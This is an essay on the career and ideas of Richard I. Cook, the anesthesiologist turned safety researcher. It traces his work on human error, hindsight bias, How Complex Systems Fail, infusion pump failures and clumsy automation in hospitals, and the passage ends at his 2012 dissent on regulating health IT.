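# Richard I. Cook: from anesthesiologist to resilience engineering researcher

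## How did an anesthesiologist come to study accidents?

Richard I. Cook (1953–2022) was an American anesthesiologist who studied how accidents happen, first in operating rooms and later in the software behind internet services. He argued that the people who do hazardous work also keep it safe most of the time, and that an investigator who looks no further than their mistakes learns little. His four-page treatise *How Complex Systems Fail* brought that view to readers well beyond medicine.

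### From supercomputers to the operating room

Cook came to medicine late. At Lawrence University in Wisconsin he designed his own degree, which included physics and urban planning, and graduated in 1975. He then worked for Control Data Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where he used punch cards to do finite element analysis (calculating how a structure behaves under load by dividing it into many small pieces). The fullest account of these years is Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook*, an obituary by three colleagues, two of whom were his business partners. They write that he decided in 1980 to go to medical school, partly because computers seemed likely to support clinical work one day. He received his MD from the University of Cincinnati in 1986.

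A DevOpsDays conference biography, *Richard I. Cook, MD*, lists supercomputer design among his work at Control Data. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), which Cook co-wrote, mentions that before he became a doctor he also designed monitoring systems for operating rooms, the kind of equipment he later relied on as a physician.

In 1987 Cook joined the anesthesiology department at Ohio State University as a researcher, to study how physicians performed and dealt with computers when something went wrong during surgery. He was still learning anesthesiology while he studied its failures. He finished his residency, the hospital training that turns a physician into a specialist, in 1994.

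Cook's partnership with David Woods, which shaped this research, began in 1988. Woods was a psychologist whose group had just moved to Ohio State's industrial engineering department. He had studied nuclear control rooms and airline cockpits, and he worked in cognitive systems engineering, the study and design of people and machines as one system that does mental work. To learn why a pilot lost track of what the autopilot was doing, a researcher in this field looks at the pilot's knowledge, the autopilot's displays and the demands of that part of the flight together.

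### What Three Mile Island changed

Much of the interest in such questions came from a nuclear accident. At four in the morning on March 28, 1979, a feedwater pump shut down at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A long and confusing chain of events followed, and part of the reactor core melted. The operators tried to stop it, but several of their actions made matters worse. The emergency water supply should have helped, but a mistake during earlier maintenance had disabled it. That mistake is a standard example of a latent failure, a flaw that exists in a system without doing harm until it combines with others.

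In an interview with the Swedish medical journal Läkartidningen (2012), Cook rejected the common explanation that operator error caused the accident. He said the plant had become impossible to control and nobody could have managed it satisfactorily, because its design kept the operators from working out what was happening. If people insisted on speaking of human error, he said, the error was that of the people who designed the reactor.

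Cook's remark about the designers comes close to shifting the blame from the operators to them, which repeats the old mistake one level up. Woods and colleagues, his own co-authors, had made this objection eighteen years earlier in the parable that opens their book. A man types the wrong number and his machine blows up, and some "enlightened people" blame the managers and designers instead of him. The designers protest that they followed the rules of their profession, others mention deadlines and budgets, and someone quietly points out that the critics have the benefit of hindsight. The enlightened people do not know what to say. Cook's claim about the control room is stronger, because if no crew could have understood the plant that night, better operators were not the remedy, whatever one thinks of the designers.

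Cook also told Läkartidningen that the modern view of safety all started with this accident. Woods and colleagues likewise credit it with drawing engineers, psychologists and regulators into fifteen years of joint debate, starting with a conference on human error in Maine in 1980. Cook's claim is fair as a statement about money and attention, but the idea was older. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook go back to 1947, when investigators of military air crashes were blaming pilots. The psychologists Fitts and Jones studied the cockpits and found that pilots misread instruments and worked the wrong controls fairly often, in ways that were predictable from the layout. The pilots usually caught the slip in time, and crashes happened when a slip coincided with something else.

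Cook took two concepts from this debate and used them for the rest of his career. One was the British psychologist James Reason's distinction between the sharp end and the blunt end. The sharp end is the people who work directly with the hazardous process, which in a hospital means the anesthesiologists, surgeons, nurses and technicians close to the patient. The blunt end is the people who shape the resources and limits of that work, such as administrators, regulators, insurers and equipment designers. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, observed that when an investigator attributes an incident to "human error", the human is usually someone at the sharp end.

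The other was hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once they know it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by asking people to estimate how likely various outcomes of a historical event had been. Those who knew the real outcome rated it as more probable, and in later experiments people did so even after being warned to guard against the effect. Woods and Cook describe a 1991 experiment that found a related bias in medicine. Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave anesthesiologists descriptions of identical care with different outcomes. The anesthesiologists consistently rated the care as substandard when the patient had fared badly and as acceptable when the outcome was neutral.

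### The corpus of cases

Anesthesiologists had begun to count their errors before Cook entered the field. In *Preventable anesthesia mishaps*, Cooper, Newbower and colleagues (1978) interviewed 47 anesthesiologists at one teaching hospital, collected 359 preventable incidents and attributed most of them to human error. Later surveys gave similar proportions. Cook and Woods wanted to know what the person at the sharp end of such an incident had known, noticed and been trying to do.

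They got the money from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. Cooper (1989), in *APSF Grant Program Supports Clinical Research*, announced the grant, which was in Woods's name. The cases were to come from Ohio State's mortality and morbidity conferences, where a department reviews its deaths and complications. Woods proposed to analyze them by process tracing, in which the analyst follows a case step by step and reconstructs what information reached the practitioner, when it arrived, and what knowledge the practitioner applied to it. Each case then becomes a coded record that the analyst can compare with the others. Gaba and Howard (1991), in *Meeting Targets Human Error in Anesthesia*, reported that Woods also analyzed comments from the experts at the conferences.

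Cook, Woods and John McDonald published the result in 1991 as *Human Performance in Anesthesia: A Corpus of Cases*. One of its cases, which Cook and Woods retell, illustrates the method. An elderly patient with diabetes, a previous heart attack and worsening heart failure needed emergency surgery to remove a clot from an artery in the arm. The patient's blood sugar was very high, and emergency room staff had given insulin and a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water. In the operating room, the anesthetist found low blood oxygen and raised it with pure oxygen by mask. The patient's blood pressure was 210/120, so he gave one drug to lower it, then a second. Within ten minutes the systolic pressure, the higher of the two figures, had dropped to 90, much further than he intended. He cut back the first drug and the pressure recovered to 140. The surgeons removed the clot. The patient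 survived, but tests later showed a heart attack had occurred sometime around the stay in the emergency and operating rooms.

Reviewers thought the anesthetist had misjudged how much fluid was in the patient's blood vessels. Patients with heart failure usually have too much, but this one probably had too little, because the diuretic and the high blood sugar were both driving fluid out as urine. A patient short of fluid reacts very strongly to drugs that lower blood pressure. The anesthetist could explain all this afterwards, so he had the knowledge but did not call it to mind when he needed it. Psychologists call this inert knowledge.

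One senior reviewer said the treatment showed "no logic whatsoever". Cook and Woods thought this was not quite right, because the anesthetist had dealt with each problem at some point but missed how the problems affected one another. They could not tell whether he misunderstood the relationship, failed to recall it, or was too busy with oxygen and blood pressure to think about it. Their own argument also implies a weakness in the method. The experts at a mortality conference know how the case ended, so hindsight affects the comments that the analyst uses as a standard.

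The corpus also led to a distinction between "acute" incidents, which appear all at once, and "going sour" incidents, in which the patient's condition, or another process the staff are monitoring, slowly gets worse. In one variety of "going sour" incident that Woods and colleagues describe in detail, an automatic system compensates for a fault. The readings drift only a little, so a serious fault looks much like a trivial one. As the fault grows, the system runs out of capacity to compensate, and the readings collapse. Staff who missed the drift may believe that the trouble began with the collapse. Early on, a serious fault differs from a trivial one in how hard the system must work to hold the readings steady, but a monitor that displays only the readings does not show this.

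### A weekend on call

Cook and Woods work through three incidents in *Operating at the Sharp End*, including one that concerns an infusion pump and one that is remarkable because nothing went wrong. In the latter, the anesthesiologist in charge on a weekend at a large hospital had three residents, and five emergency operations were waiting. Four were in one building: an in vitro fertilization, a perforated organ, an artery reconstruction in a leg and an appendectomy. The fifth, an exploratory abdominal operation, was in another building. A nurse there insisted that it go first because her team could not leave the hospital until it was over. The surgeons complained that their patients were becoming more urgent as they waited. Because the hospital was also a major trauma center, the team was supposed to be able to start a large emergency case within ten minutes.

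The anesthesiologist committed everyone, including herself, to the waiting cases. For about an hour, nobody would be free for a trauma patient or a cardiac arrest elsewhere in the hospital. No trauma patient came, and the team completed all five operations.

She had good reasons not to hold an anesthetist back. She had received no alert of an incoming trauma patient. It was still fairly early, and most trauma arrived in the late evening or early morning, so clearing the list now would free people for when she was more likely to need them. Holding one anesthetist back would have protected the next hour but could have left her with fewer people in the evening. Trauma that demanded immediate surgery came in once or twice a week. Spread evenly over the week, that makes a chance of about 1 percent in any one hour, though she couldn't work out the real odds for that afternoon. She also had other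 unknowns to weigh. The abdominal operation might turn out to be simple or complex. The artery patient probably had heart disease and deserved the most experienced anesthetist, but the operation would occupy that person for a long time.

Cook and Woods list the competing goals that anesthesiologists face: the patient's safety first, but also lower costs, fewer lawsuits, good relations with surgeons, and keeping something in reserve for emergencies. They thought it naive to say, as critics away from the scene often do, that safety should override the rest: "The safest anesthetic is the one that is not conducted." In this case, putting safety first would not even have settled the choice, since patients were at risk either way.

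If a trauma patient had died waiting, a review would very likely have found that she broke the rule about keeping an anesthetist free, even though her decision and the information behind it would have been the same. A reviewer who stopped at her decision would learn little. Many in the hospital regarded such weekends as typical, and the blunt end decides how many anesthetists are on duty. None of this proves that she decided well, and Cook and Woods do not say that she did.

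### Behind the label

*Behind Human Error*, which Cook wrote with Woods, Leila Johannesen and Nadine Sarter, uses the same anesthesia incidents alongside cases from aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power. Woods and colleagues argue that "human error" is a judgment people make after the event, influenced by the outcome, and that it describes a symptom rather than a cause. An inquiry should therefore start from the error and look for the conditions that made the task difficult. If it stops at the error, the usual remedies are to discipline someone, add rules or automate the task, and those conditions remain for the next person.

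Their oldest example dates from 1796, when the British astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook because their observations did not match. The astronomer Bessel later compared observers and found that they all differed widely. At the time, observers had to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw against a hairline in the telescope, and people do this differently. Astronomers solved the problem by changing the instruments and the task.

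The book allows that practitioners can perform badly, but it separates a poor outcome from a flaw in how someone worked, since either can occur without the other. A trauma patient may die after faultless care, and a pilot may set the autopilot wrongly and notice in time. The book argues that anyone who calls an action an error must state the standard they used to judge it. Written procedures often fit the real work badly, and complicated problems seldom have one best method, so the book suggests asking what similar practitioners would have thought or done in the same situation. This test is reasonable but hard to apply fairly, because the peers must judge the situation without letting the outcome influence them.

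In the preface to the first edition, Woods and colleagues complained that fifteen years of such research had made remarkably little impression on industry and regulators. Cook left Ohio State for a post at the University of Chicago in 1994, the year that edition appeared. A second edition followed in 2010, with the safety researcher Sidney Dekker as an additional author.

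## What did he work out at the University of Chicago?

Cook started at Chicago as an assistant professor of anesthesia and critical care, and he continued to treat patients until 2012. His colleagues at Adaptive Capacity Labs say he founded the Cognitive Technologies Laboratory there in 1996 and raised more than $2 million in competitive outside grants over the next fifteen years. That averages more than $130,000 a year, enough for a small group. He became known in these years for writing that was mostly short, much of it prompted by public alarm about hospital accidents.

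### The patient safety movement

In February 1995 a surgeon in Tampa, Florida, amputated the wrong foot of a diabetic man named Willie King. The case made national news, as did a chemotherapy overdose and several other hospital accidents of those years. Public attention stayed on the surgeon, although Deseret News' *M.D. Who Cut Off Wrong Foot Is Fined, Suspended* (1995) reported that state and federal investigators found that a series of procedural problems at the hospital had contributed.

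The National Patient Safety Foundation grew out of an October 1996 conference in California, where patients, clinicians, lawyers, regulators and researchers discussed medical error. The American Medical Association launched the foundation in 1997, modeling it on the anesthesia foundation that had paid for Cook and Woods's corpus of cases. Cook sat on the new foundation's founding board and executive committee. In *A Tale of Two Stories*, Cook and Woods (1998) compared American health care with nuclear power just after Three Mile Island. No single hospital accident was on that scale, but they thought the publicized cases together had changed public opinion in a similar way. They hoped the attention would bring money and political will, but feared a rush into programs that did little except look like progress.

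Some of the money came from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and Cook advised the head of its hospital system from 1998 to 2000. In March 1999 the VA announced four patient safety research centers, which would share $6 million over three years. Gaba (1999), in *VA System Sets up 4 Patient Safety Centers of Inquiry*, reported that Marta Render directed the one in Cincinnati, with Woods and Cook as associate directors. That center, called GAPS ("Getting at patient safety"), focused on gaps in the continuity of care.

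Cook's colleagues instead date the center to 2000, trace it to a paper he published that year and call him co-director. But Gaba's report came out a year before that paper, and *Gaps in the continuity of care and progress on patient safety* (Cook, Render and Woods, 2000) lists Cook as an associate director of the center.

### How Complex Systems Fail

Cook wrote *How Complex Systems Fail* in 1998 as a handout, an internal note of the laboratory. He revised it in 2000 and never published it in a journal. The first version fitted on two pages of card stock. The paper consists of eighteen numbered statements, each with a few sentences of explanation, and contains no data. Together, the terse, proverb-like statements form an argument.

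Cook argues that transport, health care and power generation are hazardous by nature, so people protect them with backup equipment, training, procedures and certification. These defenses mostly work, and a single fault seldom gets past them. He concludes that a catastrophe requires several small faults that happen to combine, each necessary but sufficient only together.

Complex systems always run partly broken. Removing every fault would cost too much, and before an accident it is hard to see how any one of them could matter. The faults also change constantly as staff leave, equipment ages and people make repairs. Many of the defects present before an accident were also there on days when nothing went wrong. This matters for anyone who reviews an accident, because they will almost always find old defects and earlier near misses, and will be tempted to treat them as ignored warnings.

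Hindsight makes the temptation worse. Cook adds that everything a practitioner does is a gamble, because the outcome is uncertain. After an accident people see that the action was a gamble and call it a poor one, but hardly anyone notices the gamble when things go well. Organizations also tend to be vague, sometimes deliberately, about how much risk they will accept in return for how much output. Whoever is on duty has to decide by acting, as the anesthesiologist did when she committed her whole weekend team to five waiting operations.

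Cook argued that systems run broken and still mostly succeed because the people on the front line make up for the faults. They shield vulnerable parts of the work, move scarce staff to where demand is about to rise, keep a way to retreat and watch for early signs of trouble. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system and changes from moment to moment, so a hospital cannot buy it as a component. Practitioners also need to know from experience where the system starts to behave badly, but the better it works, the less of this experience they get.

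The last idea is that change can introduce new kinds of failure. A new technology may remove frequent, minor failures but introduce rare, severe ones. Because these are rare, several more changes may follow before the first accident, making it hard to tell what each change contributed. Remedies adopted after accidents can have the same effect. In a one-page teaching sheet, *A brief look at the New Look in complex system failure*, Cook (1999) drew this as a "cycle of error". The usual remedies for human error make the system more complicated and brittle. After a quiet period it fails somewhere else, and reviewers blame human error again.

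Some of the eighteen points are hard to test. "Catastrophe is always just around the corner" is compatible with any number of safe years. The claim that accidents need several faults is also hard to test, because an analyst who looks long enough can nearly always find another contributor. It is better to read the treatise as instructions about where to look, and to seek the evidence in Cook's other work.

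### The case against root causes

The seventh point, the most provocative, is that it is "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a "root cause", one underlying fault that explains the rest. Hospitals and companies commonly search for one after an accident, but Cook argues that accidents have many contributors, none of them sufficient alone. He thinks people who name a single cause are satisfying a social need to blame the outcome on something specific. A footnote supports this with anthropological fieldwork on how societies construct the notion of a cause.

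An obvious objection is that an investigator can accept that no single failure was *the* cause of an accident and still fix whichever is cheapest. Suppose that a wrong-side amputation required a mistaken entry on the operating list, a consent form that nobody compared with the list, and a surgeon who did not check the chart. If each was necessary, removing any one of them would have saved the leg. Cook's own premise therefore gives the investigator three causes, each worth removing.

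Cook answers this in the fifteenth point. The same accident was already extremely unlikely to happen again, because the pattern of latent failures keeps changing. Blocking its exact path therefore achieves little, and the extra rule or device adds complexity that can conceal new failures.

This argument works well against narrow remedies, such as an extra signature for the one drug involved in a recent overdose, but it is much weaker against remedies for a whole class of accident. Florida recorded 494 wrong-site operations between 1991 and 2003, with an average of 75 a year from 2000, according to figures collected in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory. Probably few of them shared the same combination of faults, but they were all the same kind of accident. Cook and Woods themselves attribute this to the body's symmetry, which means there is always a wrong side to operate on.

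A 2015 review in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory found 18 wrong-site leg procedures that involved an injection of local anesthetic into the knee or foot at the start. In 13 of these, the team had not done a proper time-out, the pause in which everyone confirms the patient, the site and the procedure. As a possible remedy for the class, the reviewers suggested marking the skin close to the planned incision and doing a separate time-out for each procedure, which they said might have prevented some of the cases. The injections also give Cook's side some support, since a check that protects the main operation can easily leave out an injection given beforehand.

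Cook was right that no accident has one true cause, but removing a single contributor can still be useful. The contributors most worth removing are those that turn up in many different accidents.

Later writers have continued the dispute. *False Dawns and New Horizons in Patient Safety Research and Practice* (2017) criticizes root cause analysis for assuming that a bad outcome has a definable cause to find and fix, and suggests that this assumption may help explain two decades of slow progress. *From Blame to Learning* (2025) is far more positive about structured investigation, and describes the London Protocol, a method first published in 2004 that directs investigators to the conditions that made an error possible, as one of patient safety's greatest successes. Both articles reject blaming the last person to act, but they disagree about how much a hospital gains by tracing that person's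 action back to deeper causes.

### First and second stories

*A Tale of Two Stories* contains the evidence that the treatise lacks. It came out of a December 1997 workshop in Chicago, where about twenty safety researchers met a similar number of health care leaders. Cook and Woods contrasted two accounts of an accident. The first story is the simple one that people put together afterwards, in which someone near the patient made an inexplicable mistake. The second story describes how the work normally succeeds, what makes it difficult, and which weaknesses in the system sometimes let it fail. To illustrate second stories, they chose three problems that researchers had studied closely rather than famous accidents. One concerned the infusion pumps that Cook had worked on himself.

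Another was gallbladder surgery. In the 1990s surgeons largely replaced the open operation with a laparoscopic one, in which they work through small incisions and watch a video screen. Patients had less pain and went home sooner, but injuries to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine, became more frequent and more severe. The first story is that careless surgeons cut the wrong duct, but Cook and Woods point out that "no one cuts the common duct knowing that it is the common duct". A surgeon who cannot make out the anatomy can convert to an open operation, but the patient then loses the benefits of the laparoscopic one.

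Cynthia Dominguez and her colleagues studied that decision by showing 20 surgeons and surgical residents a video of a difficult operation, exactly as the original surgeon had seen it on the screen. As they watched, the participants said how comfortable they were about continuing. The researchers could identify the visual cues that made people consider converting, and the circumstances in which some carried on despite growing doubt. The findings suggested that better visual aids and training on hard cases would help. They also imply that good surgeons will sometimes convert when, in hindsight, they did not need to.

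The third problem was identifying the antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion, which technicians do from a table of test results. Philip Smith and his colleagues found that practicing technicians were wrong nearly half the time on some difficult samples, partly because the identical rows on the paper form made it easy to slip from one to the next. Few patients came to harm, largely because a later test mixes the chosen blood with the patient's own serum and catches many of the mistakes. The team built a computer aid and found that people did better with it when they solved the problem themselves and the computer checked their reasoning for errors. When the computer went first, people tended to accept its answer even if it was poor.

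These cases support much of the treatise. The gallbladder operation clearly illustrates how a change can bring new failures along with benefits, and the blood bank shows how a system full of mistakes can still be fairly safe. There is less evidence for another of Cook and Woods's conclusions, that such research shifts attention to the blunt end. Dominguez's team studied what surgeons saw and how they judged it. Cook and Woods suggest that colleagues' and administrators' reactions to a conversion influence a surgeon's next decision, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that the team did not study this directly.

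The famous accidents never got their second stories. Medicine had no equivalent of the independent board that investigates American plane crashes, so Cook and Woods had to rely mainly on newspapers. Accounts even differ on the penalty in the King case. Cook and Woods write that regulators revoked the surgeon's license to "send a message", but Deseret News reported a fine and a suspension that could end by early 1996.

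Relias Media's *Barred physician operated on wrong patient* describes the revocation, which followed a different incident. The same surgeon had put a catheter into an 89-year-old woman instead of her roommate. Two such operations by one surgeon suggest that the individual may matter as well as the system. Cook and Woods, who had heard reports of the second case, saw glimpses of a deeper story there too. They had a point, since the woman could not speak to tell anyone they had the wrong patient, and one surgeon cannot account for Florida's 494 cases.

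Cook also used a role-play to let people experience the change from one story to the other. He staged it for clinicians and managers of the VA in Ohio, and it was based on the official inquiry into a Canadian air crash. Participants start 24 hours after the accident and have to explain it. At first it looks like plain pilot error. As more information arrives, they discover the pressures that had trapped the crew.

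### Gaps

If people create safety, researchers should be able to watch them do it, and the "Gaps" paper proposed where to look. Cook and colleagues define a gap as a discontinuity in care, which can be a loss of information, a loss of momentum or an interruption. Gaps open when one shift hands over to the next, when a patient leaves hospital for a rehabilitation center, or when a nurse divides her attention between two patients. Most never cause harm, because someone expects the gap, notices it and bridges it by making a phone call or checking a chart again. Cook and colleagues thought this work so ordinary that even the people who do it barely recognize it as a separate activity.

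According to the summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, the paper analyzes two notorious cases in these terms. In an amputation like the King case in Tampa, a single fact, left or right, has to pass from the clinic to the operating list, the paperwork and the operating room, and it can be lost or changed at every handover. Hospitals know this and have checks against it. Cook and Woods took the King case as a sign that hospitals struggle to keep such checks working under pressure, not that the checks were missing. Because handovers often fail, an investigator who finds a failed one still has to find out why nobody caught it.

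Cook and colleagues recommended that hospitals strengthen people's normal ability to bridge gaps, in contrast to the usual view that systems need protection from unreliable humans. They admitted that little was known about how practitioners detect the new gaps that appear when a system changes. One risk of their advice is that a hospital that relies on its staff to bridge a gap may never close it. *Information gaps across care interfaces in home care and patient safety incidents* (2026), a survey of home care professionals in Finland, suggests that information gaps cluster where care changes quickly or several parties share responsibility. Where gaps are that predictable, standard rules for passing on information may help more than vigilance.

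### Going solid

Bridging a gap takes spare time and space, and hospitals were working hard to eliminate both. In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) described what happens when hospitals run out of them. The title is nuclear power slang. A steam boiler is manageable as long as it holds both steam and water, but when it fills completely with water it "goes solid", and its behavior changes suddenly and dangerously.

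Their model builds on one that Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, had published in 1997. It treats a hospital's current state as a point that moves inside three boundaries. Beyond the first, the hospital fails economically; beyond the second, the staff have more work than they can do; and beyond the third, performance becomes unacceptable and accidents happen. Pressure to save money pushes the point away from the first boundary, pressure to save effort pushes it away from the second, and both push it toward the third.

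Nobody knows exactly where the third boundary lies until an accident reveals it, so people keep a safety margin in front of it and hurry back when they notice they have entered the margin. If they enter it repeatedly and nothing happens, they come to regard the new position as normal, and the margin shrinks. The risk depends on how close the point is to the boundary and how far it can jump. A hospital can work near the boundary fairly safely if the point moves only in small steps.

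One of their cases shows what makes the jumps larger. Surgeons at a big American hospital were finishing a routine operation on patient A, but the recovery room was full. Patient B was there because intensive care, where B should have gone directly, had no free bed. Patient C was in intensive care but was well enough for an ordinary ward. Patient D was in the ward bed that C needed. D was ready to go home, but the relative collecting him was late, and this was holding up the operating room.

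One free bed at any stage would have broken the chain. Hospitals normally have that slack, so a delay on one ward doesn't spread to others, but this hospital had been full for weeks. In the model's terms, pressure to use every bed had moved the point close to the margin, and with no slack left, a trivial event then moved it a long way. Senior managers began to get involved in individual transfers and in when operations could start, and nurses paired each new surgical patient with someone they expected to discharge. The hospital stayed solid for about five weeks.

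Staff elsewhere had adapted in riskier ways. In another case, an anesthesiologist had already anesthetized a patient when the team called off the operation, because the intensive care patient whose bed they were counting on had gotten worse. Starting operations before a bed was free had become routine, a sign that the margin was shrinking. Some units protected themselves by claiming that an empty bed was still being cleaned, or by keeping a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for someone else. These tactics helped the units that used them and kept the hospital full. Going solid can also be profitable, because it spreads a hospital's fixed costs over more patients.

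The model fits these cases well, but it is hard to check. If only an accident reveals where the boundary is, anyone can say after an accident that the hospital crossed it. A real test would compare incidents in the same hospital when it was full and when it had beds to spare. Cook and Rasmussen offered cases instead, and acknowledged that there was little research and that the field needed a way to measure the condition.

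### The start of resilience engineering

In 2004 Cook joined a group of safety researchers in Sweden for the first meeting on resilience engineering. They discussed a proposal by Woods and the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who argued that as systems grew more complex and interdependent, designers could and should build resilience into them, meaning the capacity of people and machines together to cope with events nobody had planned for. Cook's colleagues write that his work on gaps anticipated the new field. Woods is one of those colleagues and co-wrote the "Gaps" paper, so he is not a neutral judge, but the paper, published four years before the meeting, did recommend strengthening people's ability to cope. The field's first book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, followed in 2006, and Cook co-wrote three of its chapters.

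## What did he find when computers entered the hospital?

Cook's warning that new technology brings new kinds of failure drew on research, mostly from his years at Ohio State. In the late 1980s, as drug pumps, monitors and humidifiers with microprocessors were entering the operating room, he studied how anesthesiologists coped with them. Twenty years later he argued that the US government should regulate hospital software as strictly as defibrillators.

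### The pump that was off

An infusion pump feeds a drug into the patient's bloodstream at a set rate. The model Cook studied controlled the rate by counting drops as they fell through a small chamber. A heart surgery team needs several of these pumps at once because it has to raise or lower blood pressure quickly with powerful drugs that wear off fast.

Cook and Woods describe a coronary bypass operation in which the team had set up five pumps at the start of the day. As the surgeons opened the breastbone, the patient's systolic pressure rose above 160, and a physician started the pump that held sodium nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure. An alarm sounded, with a message that nothing was flowing. Someone had left a valve further down the line closed. The physician opened it and restarted the pump, but the same alarm went off. By then the pressure was falling anyway, so the physician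 switched the pump off.

The pressure kept falling, to below 60. Extra fluid did not help, but repeated doses of drugs that raise blood pressure did, and the team quickly put the patient on the heart-lung machine. They did not notice until they were hanging a bag of another drug that the nitroprusside bag, full before the operation, was empty. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

Someone had assembled the pump in a way that let the drug flow freely once the valve was open. The drug then ran through in a continuous stream. The pump detected flow by counting separate drops, so it registered no flow and repeated its alarm. Pressing "off" cut the pump's power but left the line open.

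While looking for the cause, the physicians checked the pump, saw that it was off and ruled it out. They could not easily see that the drug was flowing, because the sensor covered the drip chamber, foil that protected the drug from light hid the shrinking bag, and the tubes of five pumps were hard to tell apart. Even so, they chose an ideal drug to counteract the nitroprusside without knowing that the patient was getting any.

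The manufacturer and the senior practitioners blamed the incident on operator error. A week later, something similar happened to one of the senior practitioners. This time the anesthesiologists realized the pump was responsible, because it was delivering drug with a blank screen, which everyone had thought impossible. They called Cook's team, who arrived to find the drug running into a garbage can instead of the patient.

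This call probably came in 1991 or earlier, since a paper on such a case was already in press in 1991. Cook's colleagues at Adaptive Capacity Labs date it to 1992, perhaps because he, Woods and their colleague Michael Howie published their account of the incidents that year.

The researchers took the pump away still in its failed state. Over the next 48 hours Cook, who knew some electronics from ham radio, built an apparatus to show what was happening inside it. With a video recorder running and the manufacturer's representative present, the team varied the setup of a second pump until it failed in the same way. They then watched staff use the pumps in surgery and tested them in an engineering laboratory. Two more incidents occurred during the project, which lasted nearly nine months and had no funding.

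Cook and Woods report that the team found ambiguous alarms, several hidden modes of operation, and a setup with many steps that were easy to omit or get wrong. Staff sometimes misassembled the pumps in normal use without harm, because the other conditions for an accident were missing. A sideways jolt could also throw drops out of the sensor's path, after which the pump might stop the flow and restart it unpredictably. The team later heard of a patient on one of these pumps who had become unstable on the way to intensive care, though nobody could establish whether the pump had contributed.

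The team designed a better interface that showed what the pump was doing alongside what the user had asked for, kept a visible history, and included a control that physically stopped the flow. The incidents fit Cook's view that accidents need several faults at once, but they also support the objection that removing one fault can be enough to prevent an accident. If the original "off" button had closed the line, the drug would have stopped when the physician pressed it, no matter how badly someone had assembled the pump.

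The researchers also searched incident reporting systems for similar cases and found nothing useful. The manufacturer had sent a brief report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. In it, the manufacturer mentioned a "custom" setup, stated that the device had worked as designed, and implied that the user had behaved erratically.

Things had not improved much by 2004, when Cook's Chicago laboratory produced a poster on another pump, *How Infusion Device Interface Design Contributes to Adverse Events*. In it, Nemeth, Conran and colleagues describe a resident who had to give dexmedetomidine, a sedative missing from the pump's drug library. The resident wanted to use the library's settings for a similar drug. The attending physician thought it safer to program the right drug directly, since colleagues might otherwise misread what the patient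 was getting. The pump had no "clear" function, so the resident switched it off and on to erase the old program. By the time the resident entered the dose, the pump had changed its unit from micrograms per hour to micrograms per minute without any notice, and the patient received the drug sixty times too fast. The attending physician noticed a slow heartbeat and a depleted syringe, and the two reversed the overdose. Nemeth and colleagues add that manufacturers still typically responded to such reports by blaming human error.

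### Clumsy automation

Cook was also studying a computer that worked as its makers intended. Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, followed the introduction of a new patient monitoring system for heart surgery, which was more integrated than the equipment it replaced and had different displays and automatic functions. Weltner (1991), in *"Human Factors" Improve Safety; Anesthesia Applications Sought*, reported that Cook had already presented the research at a conference in Orlando in October 1990. Gaba and Howard place the study in Ohio State's cardiac operating rooms.

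Cook and Woods used process tracing, the step-by-step method they had applied to their corpus of cases, but this time they could watch the work as it happened. They observed 22 operations, most of them with the patient on a heart-lung machine. The new system gave the anesthesiologists more to think about and more to do, and this extra work tended to come when they were already busiest. Cook and Woods call this "clumsy automation". Five extra minutes of setup on a quiet morning is a nuisance, but a system that needs attention while the patient is coming off the heart-lung machine can take the anesthesiologist's attention away from the patient.

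The anesthesiologists responded in two ways. They adjusted the system to suit heart surgery, which Cook and Woods call system tailoring, and they changed their own routines to suit the system, which they call task tailoring. In one example of task tailoring, a practitioner ran all the infusion pumps at a high rate into a garbage pail for several minutes before the patient came in. If no alarm sounded, the practitioner turned them down and switched them off, ready for use. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, which appears to report the same monitoring study, suggests that researchers could use such tailoring to learn how people really handle data and make decisions.

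AHRQ PSNet's *Adapting to new technologies in the operating room* (2015) concludes that the discussion applies to most new technology. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 22 operations with one monitoring system. Cook and Woods also watched people who were still learning the system, so some of the burden may have faded with practice. But successful tailoring makes a bad design harder to spot, because the staff do the extra work and the manufacturer hears few complaints.

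A smaller study explains why nobody catches such problems before a hospital buys the machine. In *Evaluating the Human Engineering of Microprocessor-Controlled Operating Room Devices*, Cook, Potter and colleagues (1991) evaluated a humidifier, which warms and moistens the gas a patient breathes under anesthesia. They first checked it against an industry list of about 180 criteria. Sixty applied, and the humidifier met all but eight. Most of the failures involved details such as the color of a display or the position of a button, and minor changes would have fixed them.

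They then ran the humidifier in a laboratory, varied the settings and introduced faults. It had two modes, warm-up and normal, but did not indicate which one it was in. The low-temperature alarm meant that the gas was warming too slowly in warm-up mode, but that it was too cool in normal mode. Some alarms cleared by themselves, while others shut off the heating until the user carried out the right reset procedure, and the humidifier did not clearly indicate this either. The checklist had not revealed any of these problems. Staff still preferred the new humidifier to the old one, which took longer to set up and needed more maintenance.

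In Chicago, Cook later studied near misses and injuries that involved electronic records, computerized ordering of drugs and tests, and bar-coded medication, where a nurse scans a code to check that the drug matches the patient. His colleagues write that, as this research had predicted, poor designs later created new bottlenecks and risks that outweighed the promised benefits. Research on accidents alone cannot establish that the risks outweighed the benefits, because it covers cases where a confusing screen leads a nurse to give the wrong drug but usually misses the wrong drugs that the scanner catches. Comparing the two would require counting errors before and after a hospital installed the system.

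### The dissent

In 2011 Cook served on a panel of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health. The panel was examining the safety of health information technology (health IT), which includes electronic records, computerized ordering and the networks that exchange patient data. Cook disagreed with the panel's position on regulation and wrote an alternative to its ninth recommendation. In *Dissenting Statement* (Cook, 2012), he called on the health secretary to direct the FDA to regulate all health IT as Class III medical devices.

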